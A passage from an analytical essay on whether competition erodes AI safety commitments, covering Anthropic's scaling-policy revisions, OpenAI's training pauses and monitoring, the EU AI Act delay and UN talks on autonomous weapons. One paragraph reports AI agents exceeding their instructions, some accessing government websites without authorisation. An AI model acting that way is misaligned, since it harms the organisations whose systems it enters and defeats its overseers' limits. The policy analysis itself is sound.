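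The commercial results were mixed evidence for the premise that a restrained competitor loses ground to less careful rivals. Liang reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. Some consumers evidently liked the refusal, or at least noticed Anthropic because of it. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June, according to news reports, but Lin had already blocked the measures by then, so the growth does not show how much business a company would lose by refusing without a court's protection.

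### Pressure from competitors and pressure from the state

In Anthropic's case the demand came from the government. Competitors made it more credible, because Hegseth could say that others would accept it. An ordinary customer could have used the same tactic, but only the government could order federal agencies to stop using Claude or tell defence contractors to cut ties with the company. Competition between AI companies does not explain those measures.

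Having fewer competitors might not have helped Anthropic. If Claude had been the only suitable model, the Pentagon could not have turned to OpenAI and would have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. A state can overcome a company's refusal by finding a replacement or by forcing the company to comply.

Google faced no comparable threat in public when it dropped its list, and Anthropic's refusal a year later shows that a company could refuse under much heavier pressure. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Anthropic was defending much narrower limits. It had already accepted offensive cyber operations and partially autonomous weapons, and its remaining limits covered two uses that the Pentagon said it had no plans for. A company asked to give up a broad ban on weapons would have had more revenue at stake.

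A joint refusal would have put the Pentagon in a harder position. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits, so the companies may have been in something like a stag hunt. The Pentagon dealt with them separately and gave Anthropic three days to decide, which left them little time to build trust.

The government's objection that unelected executives should not set limits on the military would still apply if several companies refused together. Limits set by law would not face this objection. If Congress banned the bulk purchase of citizens' data, as Amodei proposed in June, "all lawful uses" would no longer include that practice, whichever company supplied the model.

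## Company promises to pause when safeguards fall short

In the week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy, and several others later copied parts of it, so the policy's history is a good test of whether one company can keep a limit that its rivals do not share.

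### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

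Each level came with required safeguards. Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to make it hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before Anthropic released one, experts had to try and fail to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if the safeguards were not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

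The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the computing power at which it expected the danger to begin, and to test again after every fourfold increase in computing power. If it expected the danger to begin at 600 units, the threshold would be 100. If a model narrowly passed at 99 units, Anthropic would next test it at 396, still well below 600.

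To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic also promised in its 2023 policy not to treat its own model as safer just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It would loosen its rules because of a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

That strict rule lasted about a year. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, added a much broader exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Many people still believed the duty to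 pause was unconditional, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
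| **If safeguards are not ready** | Use stopgaps, or else pause training, withdraw the model or delete it | No general duty to pause |
| **Protection against theft by states** | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **Plans for future safeguards** | Mostly undefined | A public safety roadmap with goals that are not binding |
| **Reporting** | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |
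| **Outside review** | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | Also a review of some risk reports |

The risk reports cover Anthropic's internal-only models if these are significantly more dangerous than its public ones. Each report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report.

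Outside review is required only if a model could double the pace of AI progress and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. Williams and Freund object that the company is largely evaluating itself. They also note that the risk reports contain roughly what California and the European Union already expect from developers, so the reports probably added less to Anthropic's obligations than it might seem.

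An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a model that could double the pace of progress and clearly no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay until it does.
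- If one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

When Anthropic is ahead, it can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows, like the leader in the 2013 race model. The appendix requires no delay in a close race with even one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

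Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times between April and July. Version 3.4 (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. A more substantial change in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so management no longer controls either decision alone. But in July Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

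### Whether competition caused the revision

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 resembled the erosion argument. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

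Anthropic did not name a rival, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The revision is therefore good evidence for the third premise of the erosion argument, because a company acted on its expectation that others would be less careful, but it is not evidence for the second premise, because Anthropic did not claim that its restraint had weakened its competitive position.

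Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. It said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that governments had moved slowly on safety and were putting competitiveness first. It also said some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

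Anthropic had documented the problem with thresholds long before 2026. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety margin, and it dropped the margin from the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Biological weapons were also difficult to assess. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such trials ended, and the results were still ambiguous.

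On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the whole job of a junior researcher. Two weeks later it removed the threshold for that ability. Crossing the threshold would have required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It would not have forced a pause, so the timing of the removal is less suspicious than it looks.

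Anthropic has since rewritten the replacement threshold twice. In the July version, a model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly help double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the researchers' output with AI would not count if a shortage of chips kept the overall pace steady.

Competition, or the expectation of it, probably explains why Anthropic dropped the duty to pause, while measurement problems explain much of the rest of the rewrite. Vague thresholds do not explain the end of that duty, because version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so uncertainty would have led to more pauses. That is a reason to abolish pauses only if they have a serious drawback, and by Anthropic's own account the main one is that rivals keep going. The appendix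 supports this reading, since Anthropic still promises to delay when it is well ahead or when all its rivals are careful, although the thresholds are no clearer in those situations.

Anthropic kept the Level 3 safeguards, which it had activated in May 2025 and found it could run unilaterally at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the parts of the promise that were not yet expensive but were likely to become so.

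Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not follow. They point out that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also argue that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of spending on safety, or board approval before releasing its strongest models. Neither promise would have set it back much in a race.

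### How clauses about rivals can lower standards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it

- rigorously confirms what the other developer did;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
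- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision, although the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's exception is looser. The company wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

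OpenAI's last condition should keep companies that know each other's safeguards from lowering their own in turn. Suppose two companies each score 60 out of 100 for their safeguards, and each may lower its score as long as it stays 1 point above the other. If both know the true scores, neither may lower its own. But if each underestimates the other by 5 points, one company believes its rival is at 55 and drops to 56. The other then believes its rival is at 51 and drops to 52. After five drops in all, the lower score is 40, and each company still believes its safeguards are stronger than its rival's.

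The slide in this example stops if the required margin is at least as large as the error. Outside inspectors could reduce the error. But if a third company really does score 30, the other two may drop to 31 even with accurate information. Preventing that would require a minimum that applies whatever rivals do, such as Anthropic's promise to keep its Level 3 safeguards or a limit set by law.

The condition about overall risk could also act as a minimum, depending on the danger. Suppose one careless company creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If terrorists need only one unguarded model to make a weapon, a second adds little risk. But if each company's model could escape control independently, a second careless company would raise the chance to 19 percent and a third to 27 percent. Anthropic's 2025 footnote calling its own addition to the risk "small" is therefore more convincing for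 misuse than for loss of control.

Anthropic used to start with strong requirements for future models and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker requirements and raises them if rivals are careful. This makes it less likely that companies will lower their requirements. But if every company adopted the same rule, they might end up in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, with each waiting for the others to raise theirs first.

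### Companies that accepted a cost

In the summer of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company did so because of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

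The framework had required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under its strictest security rules. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether those new rules count as the safeguards the framework had left undefined.

OpenAI did not wait for its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI had a clause that might have excused weaker safeguards if a rival was careless, but did not mention it in its announcement.

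In September, OpenAI disclosed a longer list of problems, including AI agents that had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During the pause it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was more persistent at completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

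These decisions are evidence against the claim that a company in a close race will always put speed first. But they also had commercial advantages, because customers do not want an agent that ignores its instructions, and a model that breaks into other organisations' systems could expose its developer to lawsuits. Political pressure was growing, and OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. One training pause lasted about two weeks and another eleven days, but building safeguards against the best state hackers might take years.

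The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot later published the model's weights, so it cannot monitor everyone who runs the model. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after such a release, although a skilled user could train the missing knowledge back in.

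Moonshot does not seem to have lost its position by making this sacrifice. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. Such restraint can also help when rivals do not copy it, as one company's slowdown does in Gan's model.

### Whether safety standards spread

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer and the best practices eventually become law. It counts this as a partial success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. OpenAI also gave direct evidence of copying when it wrote, in a footnote to its 2025 framework, that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

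But governments deserve part of the credit. Anthropic based its first policy partly on work by the testing organisation now called METR and on emerging government proposals. Britain was already encouraging companies to adopt such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others promised governments they would publish them. Some of the 11 companies might therefore have written policies even if Anthropic had not.

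A framework can also spread without its strictest parts. Anthropic's 2023 rule against using rivals as an excuse did not become the industry standard. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now cite version 3.0 to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. OpenAI, however, has so far moved towards stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it, though it called a full safety case an aspiration.

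The strongest part of Anthropic's claim is that safety frameworks have spread into law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them from frontier developers, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. These requirements make it harder for a company to abandon its framework altogether. But California's law lets each developer write its own framework and change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, but not if it withdraws the promise first.

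## The European Union's AI Act and the push for competitiveness

The AI Act binds every company that sells AI in the European Union, including American and Chinese ones, and only the EU can change it. This makes it a test of whether binding law resists competitive pressure better than companies' own safety frameworks, which they can withdraw. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties on the most sensitive uses of AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them by sixteen months.

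### How the Act protects people

Article 5 of the original text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), bans eight practices. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their conduct justifies. For example, a city may not use a score based on residents' social media posts to decide who gets public housing. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime.

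Some of these bans are almost absolute, while others allow exceptions for competing interests. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for a kidnapped child, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

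The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on their developers and users. Many of these systems help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or asylum, or whom the police investigate. Developers must test them for bias and other risks, document how they work, and design them so that a person can oversee and overrule them. Anyone who uses such a system to make decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so.

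Public authorities, banks that score borrowers, and life and health insurers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will supervise the system and how people can complain, then notify the regulator. A private employer that screens job applicants does not have to make this assessment.

The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. It therefore covers a police force that uses AI to find burglars, but not an intelligence agency that uses it to map who citizens associate with. The Act would have been little help in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

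### The pressure to loosen the rules

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness to the European Commission, the EU's executive. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, and partly blamed complicated digital rules. On AI, he described a trade-off between strong advance safeguards for fundamental rights and lighter rules that would encourage investment. He also blamed expensive energy, scarce venture capital and a market still divided along national lines, problems that no change to the AI Act would fix.

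At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. The same week, the Commission announced it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It said it saw no prospect of agreement.

Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act that June, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission replied that there would be no pause. But in September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay.

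The next day, the European Commission gave way with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would have delayed the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It would also have ended companies' duty to train their staff about AI, and the duty to register certain systems that their developers considered harmless.

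### What the EU adopted in 2026

The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for an amended version in June, 57 against and 174 abstentions. National governments approved it two weeks later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act as follows:

| | Original Act | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
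| **High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, policing and migration** | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices** | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| **Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content** | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale, with no change for new ones |
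| **Staff knowledge of AI** | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development, without guaranteeing any level |
| **Systems in high-risk fields that developers consider harmless** | Developers must register them and summarise why they are harmless | Developers must still register them, but without the summary |
| **Assessment of effects on fundamental rights** | A separate assessment that complements any data protection assessment | May reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
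| **Banned practices** | Eight | Ten |

The amendment did not change the eight existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes. Developers of the most powerful models must still assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over large companies, including the right to inspect their premises and to impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

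The new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces sexual material involving children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to systems made to produce such material and to general image generators that foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union gave the victims' human dignity as one of its reasons for the bans. The Commission had not proposed them, and legislators added them to a bill meant to lighten the rules.

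The delay will affect some people long after 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of a model if the developer sold the first copy before the duties started. A private employer could buy a hiring system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither the employer nor the developer would have to meet the high-risk duties. Frequent redesigns will limit this loophole, but the delay gives developers sixteen more months to use it.

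The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The amendment left the starting date for this right at August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use the right before then. EU data protection law already gives a rejected loan applicant some protection by restricting fully automated decisions.

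### Missing standards or competitive pressure

The official explanation for the delay is that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, and that many countries had been slow to set up regulators. The record supports this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without standards, a small developer might pay lawyers and engineers to guess what a regulator would accept, and their guess could be wrong.

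However, missing standards explain only some of what the EU delayed. A bank does not need a technical standard to tell borrowers that it uses AI, or to consider how its system might harm them. The EU could have started these duties on time and postponed only the ones that depended on standards. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late, though that would have taken time too.

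More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but worried about the delay and advised against dropping the registration duty. They also wanted companies to be allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, only when strictly necessary to detect bias. Legislators followed the advice on registration and sensitive data.

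Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". This is some evidence against the claim of a historic rollback in the case of the AI Act, since a supporter of deregulation would presumably have acknowledged one.

Most plausibly, the missing standards made some delay necessary, and competitive pressure made legislators willing to delay longer than they had to and to trim other duties. The Commission already knew that the standards bodies had missed one deadline when it ruled out a pause in July 2025. By November they had missed a second, but the Commission had also heard from Draghi, France and Germany, so the timing does not show how much each cause contributed.

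### Whether the rules held back European AI

Europe's AI industry is much smaller than America's. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. But the AI Act can hardly have caused this gap, because its first rules applied only from February 2025 and its high-risk duties have never applied. Investors might have stayed away because they expected the rules, but Europe was already far behind when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

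The evidence about the EU's older data protection law is better. Draghi cited research which found that the law raised data costs for European companies by about 20 percent compared with American ones. Meta also withheld some AI models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, although its dispute was mainly about using personal data for training. These cases make it plausible that the high-risk duties will be expensive, particularly for small companies. But they do not show that delaying the duties will help Europe catch up with the leading American developers, which would still have more capital and computing power.

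The Act also weakens the erosion argument's premise that a restrained competitor loses ground to less careful rivals. An American company selling a hiring system in Europe has the same duties as a European one, so neither gains an advantage there by being careless. A European company could still be worse off abroad if it had to spread the cost of compliance over fewer sales than a large American rival.

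### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires states to protect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the development and use of AI. Unlike the AI Act, the treaty has no list of banned practices or high-risk uses.

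States must apply the treaty to their own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to national security, although they are expected to respect international law there, including human rights. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a blanket exemption. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly wanted tighter limits on the exemption and urged every member state to apply the treaty fully to companies.

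Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that negotiators lowered the level of protection from draft to draft, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. It is hard to tell whether competition was the reason, because negotiators settled the most contentious points in confidential meetings. A 2020 feasibility study had already presented a treaty of broad principles as one option. Its arguments for that option were that detailed duties could be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to join a looser treaty.

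The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

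The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would apply it to companies through the AI Act. Ten weeks later, it postponed the Act's main duties on companies that sell or use high-risk AI. The delay broke no treaty obligation, since the treaty was not yet in force, but the EU's promise to apply the treaty to companies is only as strong as the AI Act's requirements.

### What the force of law preserved

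The EU had made a more precise promise than Google or Anthropic, with fixed duties, dates and fines. Draghi identified the United States and China as the rivals, but the amendment names no rival and mentions competitiveness mainly as a reason for better standards. Europeans kept every ban already in force and gained two more, but lost at least sixteen months of protection from high-risk systems.

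Legal procedure helped preserve some of the AI Act's protections. Google removed its list of forbidden uses with a blog post, but the Commission needed the agreement of Parliament and national governments to change the Act. That took almost eight months and gave the data protection authorities a formal chance to object, which is how the registration duty survived. Legislators also replaced the Commission's flexible starting dates with fixed ones, so the high-risk duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another law.

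The bans may also have survived because they cost European companies little. Few make money from social scoring, whereas many sell or use software for hiring and lending. The EU postponed the limits that would have been expensive for its industry before anyone had to obey them, much as Anthropic withdrew the parts of its pause promise that were about to become burdensome. Companies that have already paid to comply may have less reason to seek another delay, and might oppose one that helped competitors who had not prepared.

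## Negotiations on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exclude national defence, so neither limits what an army may do with AI. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons separately, at the United Nations in Geneva, since 2013. In these talks, opponents of the weapons use human dignity as a legal argument. They say that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates the victim's dignity, even if the attack is otherwise lawful.

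An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone is autonomous if its operator tells it to search a valley and attack any truck it finds, but not if the operator steers it onto a truck. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets in advance.

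### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have the power of life and death over people. A machine can match a person's shape, heat or movements to a profile, but it cannot recognise the person as someone with a life to lose. A soldier taking aim may decide not to shoot after noticing that an enemy is trying to surrender, or out of pity. In later work Heyns argued that killing by algorithm removes this possibility and treats people as mere targets. His objection covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, because people keep their dignity even when the laws of war allow an army to kill them.

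The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that it matters how people die in war, including how someone decided to kill them. In a working paper for the August talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. This does not fully separate targeting objects from targeting people, since a tank is military by nature and usually has a crew. The Holy See is stricter. Pope Leo's encyclical requires "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over any use of force, according to Love (2026) in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*.

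One reply is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot does not panic or take revenge, and can hold its fire when in doubt because it has no life to protect. Heyns granted in 2013 that this might be true, but asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill would still be inherently wrong. If dignity is an absolute limit, saving lives would not justify letting machines decide. If it is an interest to be weighed, the number of lives saved matters a great deal, but a lower rate of mistakes does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose strikes under human control kill 10 civilians per 100 attacks and autonomous ones kill 6. An army that attacks twice as often because its drones need no operators will kill 12 civilians where it used to kill 10.

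Other critics, such as the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, doubt that victims are any worse off when a machine rather than a person decides to kill them. An artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away kills people whom the gunner never sees, and few would say that killing them this way shows them more respect than killing them with a drone. Defenders of the objection answer that somebody chose to shell that position and can be made to justify the choice, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill a person about whom nobody decided anything. But somebody also chose to launch the autonomous weapon, so the difference seems to be one of degree. It depends on how large an area the weapon searches, for how long, and how broadly its operators have described the target. The dignity objection is therefore strongest against a drone that spends a day searching a city for people to kill, and very weak against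 a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

The objection would survive improvements in the technology, unlike Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons, which rested mostly on the unreliability of present AI.

### Why an army might remove the human

A state that insists on human approval may lose to one that does not, which is the pressure Scharre warned about. Suppose 100 attacking drones arrive within a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One operator can approve six shots in that time, so the defender needs 17 operators, while a rival whose guns fire by themselves needs none. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, as both sides do in Ukraine, but a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit its target.

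Speed matters most in defence against missiles and drones, where no person is the target. A rule like the one the ICRC wants would let states automate these defences while keeping humans in charge of attacks on people. Jamming is a harder problem for such a rule because it cuts the operator's link to a drone attacking infantry as easily as to one attacking vehicles.

### Thirteen years of talks

Later in 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. An expert group began work in 2017 and produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the group to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

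The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report contains a working definition of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on what its makers designed it to do. A state therefore could not avoid the definition by saying it built a drone mainly for another purpose.

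The following week the members gave their views on the report, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted that the report left out ethical considerations, where the dignity objection would have belonged.

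Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. ThePrint reported in March that both governments oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, said the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty, and India warned against stigmatising new technologies.

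China said only that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 it had supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But its proposed definition covered only weapons with several extreme traits, including being impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

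Many more states want a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for one, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, up from 42 a year earlier. By November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

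### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members met for a week in November to decide what to do with the report. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), though Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. A clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of that proposal was in dispute. During Friday night its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they still wanted to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

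The members agreed to develop rules within two years without deciding whether the rules will be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. The agreement does set a deadline, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028.

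Competition may have kept Russia and the United States from committing to give up autonomous weapons. Neither had promised to do so before, so competition did not lead them to break a commitment. The evidence is circumstantial, because in September neither government named a rival or said that it feared falling behind. But the opponents include several of the leading developers of such weapons, while none of the seven sponsors is a leading military power, and those seven would give up far less under a ban. Russia might also have resisted without any race, since it uses drones every day in the war it is fighting.

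### Use in war and the Autonomous Warfare Command

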